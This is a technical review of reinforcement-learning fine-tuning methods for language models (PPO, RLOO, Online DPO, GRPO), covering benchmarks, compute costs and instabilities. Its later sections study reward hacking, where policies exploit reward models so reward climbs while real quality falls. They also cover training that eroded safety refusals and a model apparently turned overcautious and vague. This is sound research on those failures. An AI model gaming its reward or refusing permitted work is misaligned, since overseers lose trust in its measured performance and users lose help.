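| With rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

With all three changes, PPO more than doubled the share of competition problems the programming model solved. A researcher who had tried only the basic version would have concluded that PPO makes the model much worse.

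On dialogue, though, the basic version already achieved 94% of the final gain in reward. Ahmadian and colleagues also used batches far larger than 64, including 2,048 for Llama. So these three changes probably don't explain why their PPO run did so badly on dialogue, and the cause remains unclear.

### Well-tuned PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues also compared their tuned PPO with offline DPO and iterative DPO. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 42% of comparisons with offline DPO and preferred offline DPO's in 30%. Against iterative DPO, the figures were 36% for PPO and 28% for iterative DPO. The remaining comparisons were ties.

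PPO's advantage was much larger on code. On the introductory problems, iterative DPO lowered CodeLlama-34B's score from 38.6% to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%. They repeated the test on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. There, the model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted ten that had passed the public tests:

| Training | CodeContests problems solved |
|---|---|
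| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.2% |
| Offline DPO | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

After one pass through the data, the offline DPO model wrote a lot of meaningless code. Wrong labels can't explain this failure, since the labels came from test cases and were almost always correct.

This is strong evidence that DPO can fail on hard programming problems, but Xu and colleagues didn't test Online DPO as defined here. For the introductory set, they had the base model write five programs per problem. If none worked, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. On hard problems, many pairs therefore contained a program that the policy would almost never write. When Lanchantin and colleagues used only the model's own responses to maths problems, Online DPO did about as well as GRPO. The failure that Xu and colleagues found may therefore come more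 from the unfamiliar responses than from the DPO loss.

They didn't test RLOO either. Their result weakens the claim that PPO works poorly for language models, but it doesn't show whether a well-tuned PPO would beat a well-tuned RLOO.

### RLOO against Online DPO

Noukhovitch and colleagues ran both methods on two tasks. On forum summaries, PPO did better than both RLOO and Online DPO when every update used fresh responses. This agrees with the REBEL experiments, where PPO beat the DPO loss on generated pairs by more than four points at both model sizes. The policy in the summarization test had only 410 million parameters, but the result shows that PPO can do best when its responses are fresh and its settings are sensible.

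The other task was GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths problems. Noukhovitch and colleagues started with Rho-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, that had been given supervised training on worked solutions. A response earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. For both methods, the model generated four responses to each problem. RLOO trained on all four, while Online DPO trained on only the best and the worst.

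| Method | Test problems solved | Responses generated | Responses used in training | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 40.3% | – | – | – |
| PPO, from another paper | 50.3% | About 650,000 | About 650,000 | 864 |
| RLOO | 50.0% | 516,096 | 516,096 | 385 |
| Online DPO | 52.2% | 516,096 | 258,048 | 218 |

The difference in accuracy is too small to show that Online DPO is better. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the gap of 2.2 points could easily be chance. Scores could also vary with the random seed, but Noukhovitch and colleagues report one score per method and don't mention repeating the runs with different seeds. Online DPO also moved the model slightly further from its starting point.

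The difference in time is more convincing. Online DPO took 218 minutes and RLOO took 385, mostly because Online DPO trains on half as many responses. Training took about half of each 25-second Online DPO step, so doubling the training time would lengthen the step to about 38 seconds and the whole run to about 325 minutes. That increase accounts for roughly two-thirds of the difference between the two methods.

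The same saving didn't carry over to RLOO. In preliminary runs, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained it on only the best and worst of four responses, and the results were worse. This fits the theory, because RLOO, unlike DPO, needs a random sample from the policy, and the best and worst of four aren't one.

They also report that Online DPO needed almost no tuning on this task, unlike RLOO and PPO. For a small team, less tuning could matter more than two points of accuracy.

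The PPO figure is a weaker comparison because it comes from Kazemnejad and colleagues, who sampled eight responses per problem and ran PPO on four A100 processors. Noukhovitch and colleagues used four L40S processors, which have less memory. They consider the two set-ups comparable in speed, but different code could still explain some of the difference in time. Kazemnejad and colleagues also developed VinePPO, a version of PPO that uses many more samples. It solved 53.4% of the problems but took about 68 hours, compared with less than four hours for Online DPO.

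### A chatbot comparison, and the effect of length

In the chatbot experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Online DPO had a higher win rate than PPO but also wrote longer answers:

| Answers from | Average length in tokens | Win rate against human answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 180 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 198 | 31.8% |
| PPO | 220 | 53.0% |
| Online DPO | 286 | 57.2% |

Online DPO's answers were 30% longer than PPO's, and the two models got similar scores from the reward model used in training, so GPT-4o's preference for Online DPO may partly reflect length. Length can't explain everything, since PPO's answers were only 11% longer than the starting model's but had a win rate 21 points higher.

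Noukhovitch and colleagues probably also tuned PPO less carefully than Online DPO. They reused the settings they had chosen for Online DPO and changed only β, from 0.03 to 0.01, because the original value worked badly. They think PPO lost because it is unstable and its best settings are hard to find. Those are fair practical objections, but the comparison doesn't show how good PPO would be with the right settings.

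### Later comparisons with GRPO

GRPO is a common point of comparison for methods without a critic. Lanchantin and colleagues found that Online DPO matched GRPO on maths and beat it on everyday requests. Their version of GRPO was close to RLOO apart from the KL penalty, so this result is the best available hint of how RLOO would compare with Online DPO on a larger model.

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained models on the Countdown Game, a number puzzle, then tested them on general reasoning benchmarks. The study did not include RLOO or Online DPO, but two of its findings concern choices that RLOO users also face.

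Larger groups made both GRPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant with different clipping and a rule for replacing uninformative groups, more stable and more accurate. For RLOO, however, Noukhovitch and colleagues found no difference between four and eight responses per problem on GSM8K, and Ahmadian and colleagues found no consistent difference between two and four. The benefit of a larger group probably depends on how often small groups contain both correct and incorrect responses.

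DAPO and RLOO get no signal from a problem when the sampled responses are all right or all wrong. DAPO's replacement rule keeps drawing samples until a group contains both right and wrong responses. In Lian's tests, DAPO did best with this rule switched off. A developer who uses RLOO may therefore lose little by not replacing these groups, but Lian tested only one puzzle, and the result may not hold for harder problems.

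### What each method needs in memory

The main difference in memory is the cost of training PPO's critic. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter for a trained model, to hold its weights, gradients and optimiser values, and 2 bytes per parameter for a frozen one. If every model has seven billion parameters, the totals are:

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
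| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference, reward model | 252 GB |
| RLOO or Online DPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| RLOO or Online DPO with a maths checker | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| Offline DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |

By these figures, PPO needs 80% more memory than RLOO or Online DPO, which need the same amount. This assumes that all the models are the same size, and a critic smaller than the policy would narrow the gap. The figures leave out the working memory for generating text and computing gradients, which depends on response length and batch size.

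In the chatbot experiment, PPO took more than twice as long as Online DPO. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute this partly to the time spent training the critic and partly to the critic's memory use, which forced them to use smaller batches.

### Samples generated and samples trained on

To compare computation, suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts and the responses are all equally long. Count one unit of work each time a model writes or reads a response. Training on a response takes about three units, because computing the gradients takes roughly twice as much work as reading. With a reward model and a reference model of the same size as the policy, one pass through the prompts takes:

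| Method | Generated | Scored | Trained on | Units of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 24,000 |
| Online DPO, best and worst of four | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Online DPO, two samples | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| PPO, one sample | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| PPO, four samples | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

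RLOO with k = 4 uses 4,000 units each for writing responses, scoring them and running the reference model, plus 12,000 for training. Online DPO with four samples runs the reference model only on the two responses it keeps, which takes 2,000 units, and uses 6,000 for training. PPO's critic adds four units per response, one to predict the rewards and three to train the critic.

RLOO and Online DPO need the same amount of computation when both use two samples per prompt. Online DPO needs less only when it generates more responses than it trains on. PPO with one sample per prompt needs less computation per pass than either, so a developer with plenty of memory but slow generation might still prefer it.

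If Online DPO uses a language model as the judge, judging each pair in both orders takes 2,000 calls with two responses per prompt, or 12,000 with four if the judge compares every pair. The judge reads both responses in each call. If it is also much larger than the policy, judging can easily take more compute than everything else in the table.

Units of work are only a rough guide to time, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can process a whole response at once. Generation speed also depends heavily on the software. Noukhovitch and colleagues timed a batch of 1,024 maths responses. The standard Hugging Face library took about 60 seconds on four A100 processors, while vLLM, a library built for fast generation, took 11.5 seconds on one. That 21-fold difference in processor time is far larger than any difference between the algorithms in the table.

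With vLLM, training took most of the processor time in the GSM8K runs. One processor wrote about 1,000 responses in 12.2 seconds, and three processors then took 12.8 seconds to train on half of them. Training on a response therefore used about six times as much processor time as writing it, which made it worthwhile to write four responses and train on two. If a model writes thousands of tokens per answer, generation could take most of the time, and discarding half the responses would then save much less.

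### Safety and bias

A higher win rate doesn't guarantee a safer model. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a dataset with separate human labels for safety and helpfulness. They preferred the more helpful response when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Separate models then rated the results, with helpfulness measured relative to Beaver, an existing model trained for safety:

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
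|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 52.1% | −2.12 |
| Offline DPO | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Iterative DPO and PPO produced about equally safe models, but iterative DPO made the model less helpful than it was before. The model may have learned to refuse or give vague answers, though we can't confirm that from the scores alone. A fully online version might have done better.

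Training on fresh responses made DPO models safer. A model already fine-tuned on safe responses responded safely 71.8% of the time after offline DPO on the full set of stored pairs. One round of DPO on the model's own responses raised this to 86.7%, and a second round raised it to 99.7%. Part of the improvement may come from the labels, since a reward model labelled the new pairs and people had labelled the stored ones.

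Developers can also treat safety separately from the choice of algorithm. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They then maximise helpfulness while limiting harm. They use a REINFORCE-based method, partly because PPO keeps so many models in memory.

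After training, the algorithm runs a safety test on prompts not used in training. It estimates the average harm score and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model. Suppose the limit is 0, the average score is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 1. At 95% confidence, 1,000 test responses give an upper bound of about −0.05, so the model passes. With 100 responses, the bound is about +0.07, so the same model fails.

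Chittepu and colleagues report that their method produces safe models with high probability, and that these models are more helpful and harmless than those trained with earlier methods. The safety guarantee applies to the harm score, so it is only as reliable as the model that computes the score. The guarantee comes from the final test, which a developer could apply just as well after RLOO, Online DPO or PPO.

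Bias seems harder to remove. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with RLOO (k = 4), offline DPO and ORPO, another method that learns from stored pairs. All three used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They then measured covert bias, meaning attitudes that appear when a prompt suggests a person's race without naming it.

The researchers gave the model the same message in African American English and in Standard American English, followed by words such as "He is", and measured the probability it assigned to various personality traits. A score of zero means a trait is equally likely after both versions. The original model associated very good and very bad traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. Overt bias, measured by naming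 a racial group in the prompt, changed more easily.

The offline methods did no better, so the result isn't specific to RLOO. A likely reason is that the training data did little to reward equal treatment of dialects. RLOO can raise only what its reward model measures, and a reward for helpful and harmless answers may not depend on how a model completes a sentence about a speaker. Barnhart and colleagues also tried DPO on data translated into African American English, and the overall pattern remained. They didn't test online DPO, but it would probably have the same problem.

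### Use in practice

Published comparisons are a poor guide to what developers use. In 2024, Xu and colleagues described ChatGPT and Claude as trained with PPO, while many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO. Tülu 3 was trained asynchronously, but this doesn't show that its developers used Online DPO, because asynchronous training also works with PPO and Noukhovitch and colleagues don't name the loss function.

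RLOO has better software support than Online DPO, since TRL treats its RLOO trainer as stable and its Online DPO trainer as experimental. GRPO appears more often than RLOO in research on reasoning. Lanchantin and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Lian all tested GRPO but not RLOO under its own name. Because the two algorithms are so similar, GRPO's popularity supports learning from groups of responses more than it counts against RLOO.

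## What makes training unstable, and what helps?

A training run can fail without crashing if most of its computation goes to responses the model learns nothing from, or if the reward rises while the answers get worse. Some of these problems come from the reward and affect both methods. Others come from the DPO loss or from how the code applies the KL penalty.

### Prompts that give no signal

With right-or-wrong rewards, neither method gets a reward signal from a group of k responses that are all right or all wrong. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calls these silent groups. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of a silent group is

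p^k + (1 − p)^k

| Success rate | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.5% | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% |

The loss matters more at 0.05 than at 0.95, where the model has little left to learn.

In practice, many prompts give no training signal. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of the maths problems in each batch. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that only about 20% of prompts gave a signal when two small models learned to use software tools. The problem can also grow during training. In *DAPO* (2025), the share of prompts with only correct responses kept rising, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch and made the gradient noisier.

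A group of responses that all receive the same reward can still change the model through the KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO test on 190 maths problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The KL term dominated the updates, so training on these problems mainly held the model near its starting point. RLOO's penalty has a similar effect, because the log-ratios still differ within a group when the rewards are equal.

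Larger groups are the simplest remedy, but the benefit soon levels off. When Lanchantin and colleagues raised GRPO's group size from 4 to 8 responses, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 55.7% to 58.1%, but with 12 responses it was 57.6%. The standard errors are about 1.3 points, so even the first gain is uncertain.

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward and draws more prompts until the batch is full. This doesn't change the direction of RLOO's average reward gradient, since the discarded groups added nothing to it. But it can require generating many more responses. If every prompt has a success rate of 5% and k = 4, filling a batch of 64 groups takes about 345 prompts and 1,380 responses.

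A developer could instead keep sampling the same prompt until it has one right and one wrong response. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of samples as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is 3 at a success rate of 50%, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%. According to the paper, published results with dynamic sampling usually count learning steps, and the number of sampling steps can be five times higher, so a curve that seems to show faster learning may leave out a lot of extra generation.

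Screening prompts before generation avoids that computation. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) trains an estimator alongside the model and keeps the prompts predicted to be of medium difficulty. The estimates must change as the model improves, because a problem that was too hard earlier in training may now be useful. The tool-calling study found that a filter fixed before training was unreliable for this reason.

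Sometimes the problem is the checker. *TinyV* (2025) reports that false negatives, correct answers that the checker rejects, averaged 20% of responses in one set-up. Suppose a model solves a problem 25% of the time, but the checker rejects 40% of its correct answers. The measured success rate is then 15%, and with k = 4 the chance of a silent group rises from 32% to 52%. When the checker accepts one correct answer and rejects another, both methods also train the model against the rejected one. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a self-published handbook based on small training runs, suggests that if reward stays at zero, developers should first check the spread of rewards within groups and the code that extracts the final answer.

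### Near-ties

A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so groups that provide no training signal are uncommon. But Online DPO turns even the smallest difference into a preference label. If two responses score 0.51 and 0.49, the Bradley–Terry model gives the first only a 50.5% chance of being better, but Online DPO with hard labels trains on the pair as strongly as if the scores were 10 and 0. In RLOO, such a small gap produces only a very small update.

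Systematic tie-breaking does more damage than random labels, which mostly add noise because they cancel out on average. If a reward model slightly favours longer text, length will decide most near-ties, and Online DPO will learn from them as strongly as from clear preferences.

Pairing the best and worst of several responses makes near-ties less common, but it doesn't help if all the responses are equally good. A developer can also drop pairs with a small score gap, or replace the hard label in the loss with the preference probability, as Calandriello and colleagues do.

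### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss falls as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows, even if both responses become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss falls but the preferred responses become less probable on average.

The gradient shows how this happens. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, so the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

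preferred: ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

rejected: g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²

If g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the changes are −1 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one. Both responses become less likely, yet the margin grows by 2. This happens only when the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response has the larger one.

Razin and colleagues showed that one prompt and two single-token answers are enough. They trained models with DPO to prefer one answer to another, and recorded the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability, averaged over ten runs:

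| Model | Preferred and rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Other answers that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 99% to 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

The third result is harmless, because the probability went to answers with the same meaning. But in the first, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes", which is harmful. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it and leaves a direction that can favour something unrelated. IPO had the same problem.

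The effect can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the problem to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations. They measured this similarity with a score called CHES, which has the same form as g_w · g_l − ‖g_w‖² but uses the model's hidden representations instead of gradients. Filtering out high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response.

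### Does fresh sampling correct it?

Fresh sampling helps in part because the rejected responses are ones the model is likely to write. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a squeezing effect: lowering the probability of an unlikely token mostly benefits whichever token was already the favourite. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and the model takes one unit step against either the least or the most likely token:

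| Token | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68.3% | 43.9% |
| B | 30% | 25.3% | 44.2% |
| C | 9% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The training step that makes D less likely also makes B and C less likely, although neither was rejected. A stored response from another model may contain many tokens that, like D, the model being trained rarely produces. The model's own responses contain mostly high-probability tokens like A, and making those less likely spreads probability across the other tokens.

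Fresh sampling also brings the responses that gain probability into the comparisons. In the earlier example with three equally likely responses, training only on a comparison that preferred the second response to the first lowered the second's probability to 24% and raised the third's to 67%. Suppose the third response is the worst, and the model samples its own pairs. If every pair has equal weight, training settles at about 26% for the second response (the best), 63% for the first (the second-best) and 11% for the third (the worst). The best response is still below its original 33% because these features can't single it out, but the probability it lost has gone to the second-best response instead of the worst.

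RLOO's two-sample update has the same direction as DPO's, so a single step of either can make the better response less likely. But RLOO's average update follows the gradient of the penalised reward, and a small enough step along that gradient can't make the policy worse. Online DPO has no such exact guarantee.

The experiments mostly agree that online training limits the drop in the probability of preferred responses. Tang and colleagues saw this probability fall in every run, but least in online training. In the maths experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, it did not fall substantially in online or semi-online training, and adding an imitation term brought no benefit. However, fresh pairs aren't always safe. Razin and colleagues say that their analysis and experiments cover pairs written by the model itself, and two responses from the same model can be very similar.

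A model can improve even as the probability it gives to preferred responses falls. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that win rates first rose as this probability fell, then declined as it fell further. If the starting model learned to imitate the preferred responses, their probability has to fall somewhat as the policy shifts to better ones.

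### Exploiting the reward model

During online training, the reward model has to score new kinds of responses. When the policy produces one that the reward model overrates, both methods make similar responses more likely, so the next batch contains more of them. Even a small error can have a large effect. If the reward model overrates one of two equally good responses by 0.2, the error multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing that response rather than the other by about 7 at β = 0.1 and by almost 800 at β = 0.03.

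Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained a second reward model on its labels, optimised a policy against the second model and watched what happened to the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows

gain = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain rises, peaks and then falls. Whatever the constants, it returns to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If quality is best at a divergence of 10, the policy is no better than the starting model at 74.

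RLOO maximises the same kind of penalised reward, so it should have the same limit. A larger reward model helps, as Noukhovitch and colleagues found with Online DPO.

Offline DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov and colleagues found the same hump. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarise forum posts, with seven values of β for each. With a weak penalty, most runs performed best after only a quarter of the data. The formula above fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence, although a curve quadratic in d fitted about as well. IPO and larger models were less prone to the problem.

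Neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly predicted its win rate well, so a developer needs to test the responses separately to decide when to stop training. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the weak link to sparse data, which leave the loss with many solutions, including some that favour responses found in no pair. Online DPO would sample those responses and get feedback on them, but the judge giving the feedback makes errors of its own.

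A reward model can also lead training away from skills it measures poorly. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Online DPO on everyday requests, on maths, or on both:

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Everyday requests only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Maths, then everyday requests | 33.3 | 78.8 |
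| Everyday requests, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Both at once | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Training only on everyday requests lowered maths performance by 12 points, and training on them after maths erased all the gains from maths training. Mixing the two rewards, or training on maths last, avoided most of the loss.

Rewards computed by a program can also mislead. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When this happens, the handbook recommends looking at each part of the reward separately and checking how the model's behaviour has changed.

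### Responses that grow or shrink

Length is the easiest weakness to exploit, because a model can always write more. In the experiments on everyday requests, responses generally became longer during online and semi-online training, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to a length bias in the reward model. They chose the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward, which avoids selecting the worst checkpoints but doesn't change the reward used in training. As more direct remedies, they mention a less biased reward model and a length penalty in the loss.

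In their offline experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that a length penalty changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. They also found that a response's length predicted its log-ratio best for the smallest model and for runs with a tight KL budget, which suggests that a model with little room to change learns the simplest pattern first.

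On maths, by contrast, responses became extremely short in some of Lanchantin and colleagues' Online DPO runs. At the start of training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct, so the preferred responses tended to be short. In the runs that collapsed, the policy learned to write responses that were too short, and its validation reward fell. In stable runs, responses slowly became longer.

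### Loss of diversity

Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99% to 1% split gives 0.06. When entropy collapses, the model writes nearly the same response each time, so there are fewer differences to compare and more silent groups.

Training can make correct answers less diverse even when they all earn the same reward. Suppose a model solves a problem with a common method 40% of the time, with a rare method 4% of the time, and fails otherwise. If each response has its own logit, RLOO's average update to that logit is the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the update is 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.224 for the common method and 0.022 for the rare one. After a step of size 5, the probabilities are 85.5% for the common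 method, 3.1% for the rare one and 11.4% for failure, so the rare method has become less likely even though it always earns full reward. A KL penalty would eventually restore the original ten-to-one ratio between the two methods, which would not recover otherwise.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that entropy fell substantially during maths training with GRPO, online DPO and semi-online DPO, even where response length was stable. They saw no fall with offline DPO, but they measured its entropy on stored responses, so they may have missed one. The fall was smaller on everyday requests, perhaps because a reward model gives graded scores and improvement is more gradual.

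Lanchantin and colleagues tried rewarding entropy directly by adding an entropy term to DPO, but none of the four strengths they tested kept entropy stable throughout training. Entropy was also unstable in Verma's runs, collapsing at step 30 for a search agent and exploding in later versions.

More varied sampling may help stabilize training. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that skewed sampling makes the DPO solution more concentrated, while more even sampling makes it less concentrated. Online training could reinforce this concentration, because a policy that has begun to concentrate also produces skewed samples.

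### Whether to update the reference model

For their maths task, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model whenever they updated the generator, because Online DPO risked the length collapse described above if the reference stayed fixed. For their other task, everyday requests, they kept the reference model fixed. They think the collapse had much to do with the model's responses falling into two groups, very short and very long, but they don't explain exactly why updating the reference model prevents it.

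Updating the reference model after every step makes it identical to the policy at the start of each update, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has the same weight, β/2. The method also no longer penalises the policy for moving away from the original model. For one right and one wrong response, the update matches RLOO's two-sample update without a KL penalty, apart from a constant factor. That may be one reason Online DPO and GRPO had such similar maths scores.

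A moving reference is reasonable when a program checks the answers, and Xu and colleagues also found that it improved PPO on code. It is riskier with a reward model, because a fixed reference keeps the policy near responses that the reward model can score reliably.

Online DPO also diverged suddenly in some runs. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced this by raising epsilon in Adam, the optimiser. Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size plus epsilon. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ produces almost a full-sized step when epsilon is 10⁻⁸, but the same gradient produces only about 1% of that step when epsilon is 10⁻⁴. A small epsilon can turn near-zero gradients, which may be mostly noise, into large updates. Raising epsilon slows learning, but a higher learning rate can compensate.

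These are their main settings for online training, all with a learning rate of one millionth:

| Setting | Maths | Everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| β for Online DPO | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| β for GRPO | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Reference model for Online DPO | Updated with the generator | Fixed |
| Adam epsilon | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Limit on gradient size | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompts per batch | 64 | 32 |

The settings differ in several ways at once, so they are a starting point but not evidence for any single choice. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried changes that made no clear difference, including training DPO on every pair of right and wrong responses and adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss. Dividing GRPO's loss by response length made training less stable.

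### Where to put the KL penalty

RLOO subtracts the log-ratio from the reward and treats it as a constant. It may seem equivalent to add the same log-ratio to the loss and let the software differentiate it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that this gives no penalty at all. The reference model doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so

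E[ ∇log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] = E[ ∇log π(y|x) ] = 0

The true gradient of the KL divergence also accounts for how the parameters affect which responses the policy samples. Differentiating the log-ratio leaves that effect out, and what remains averages to zero, so the code adds only noise.

GRPO uses a different estimate, often called K3. If u is the reference probability divided by the policy's probability, K3 is u − 1 − log u, while the plain log-ratio, K1, is −log u. Both equal the divergence on average, but differentiating K3 penalises the divergence in the reverse direction, which changes the optimal policy. For two responses with equal reference probabilities, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 0.1, the worse response keeps a probability of 0.005% under the usual penalty and 4.8% under the reversed one. Tang and Munos add that for token sequences, the usual implementation doesn't follow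 the gradient of any standard sequence-level divergence.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the options with RLOO itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with five fresh responses per prompt, and varied only the estimate, its place and β:

| Estimate and place | Gradient of the KL penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Right on average | Stable |
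| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable at some values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

A calculation suggests why K3 fails in the reward. If a token has become 20 times less likely than under the reference model, K1 is −3.0, which raises the reward and helps make the token more likely again. K3 is +16.0, so the penalty makes the token even less likely, which makes the next penalty larger.

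Of the two stable options, K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on maths tests and 19% higher on college science questions, while Llama's were 16% and 4% higher. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the unbiased gradient, but the same β doesn't restrain the policy equally in both versions. Since a lower β also raised scores, some of the gain could come from a weaker effective penalty.

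All four versions are biased on old responses. Still, when Shah and colleagues trained a model on a number puzzle with asynchronous Dr. GRPO, training was stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, and unstable without a KL penalty. They note that regularly resetting the reference model can also close the performance gap between runs with and without a KL penalty.

RLOO's usual design is therefore a good default. The leave-one-out baseline also reduces the noise of the KL penalty. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) refines the estimate further by averaging over all possible next tokens at each position, which still gives an unbiased gradient. Online DPO doesn't require choosing an estimator, since its loss contains the log-ratios directly. However, hard labels weaken its constraint on the policy because the loss then has no finite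 optimum.

### Signs and remedies

| Failure | Method affected | What to monitor | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | Both | Share of groups that are all right or all wrong | Larger groups, replacing or screening prompts, checking the verifier |
| Near-ties | Online DPO | Score gap within each pair | Best-and-worst pairs, a minimum gap, preference probabilities |
| Likelihood displacement | Mainly offline DPO, sometimes Online DPO | Log-probability of preferred responses, refusal rate | Fresh pairs, filtering out similar pairs |
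| Over-optimisation | Both | Reward against an independent test, KL divergence | Stopping earlier, a better reward model, a larger β, mixed rewards |
| Length growth | Both | Average length over time | A less biased reward model, a length penalty, length-adjusted checkpoint choice |
| Length collapse | Online DPO on maths | Lengths of preferred and rejected responses | Updating the reference model, slower training |
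| Entropy collapse | Both | Next-token entropy, pass@k | No reliable remedy yet; a KL penalty or more varied sampling may help |
| Sudden divergence | Online DPO | Gradient size, validation reward | A larger Adam epsilon |
| Ineffective KL penalty | RLOO | Whether changing β changes the KL divergence | The plain log-ratio in the reward, treated as a constant |
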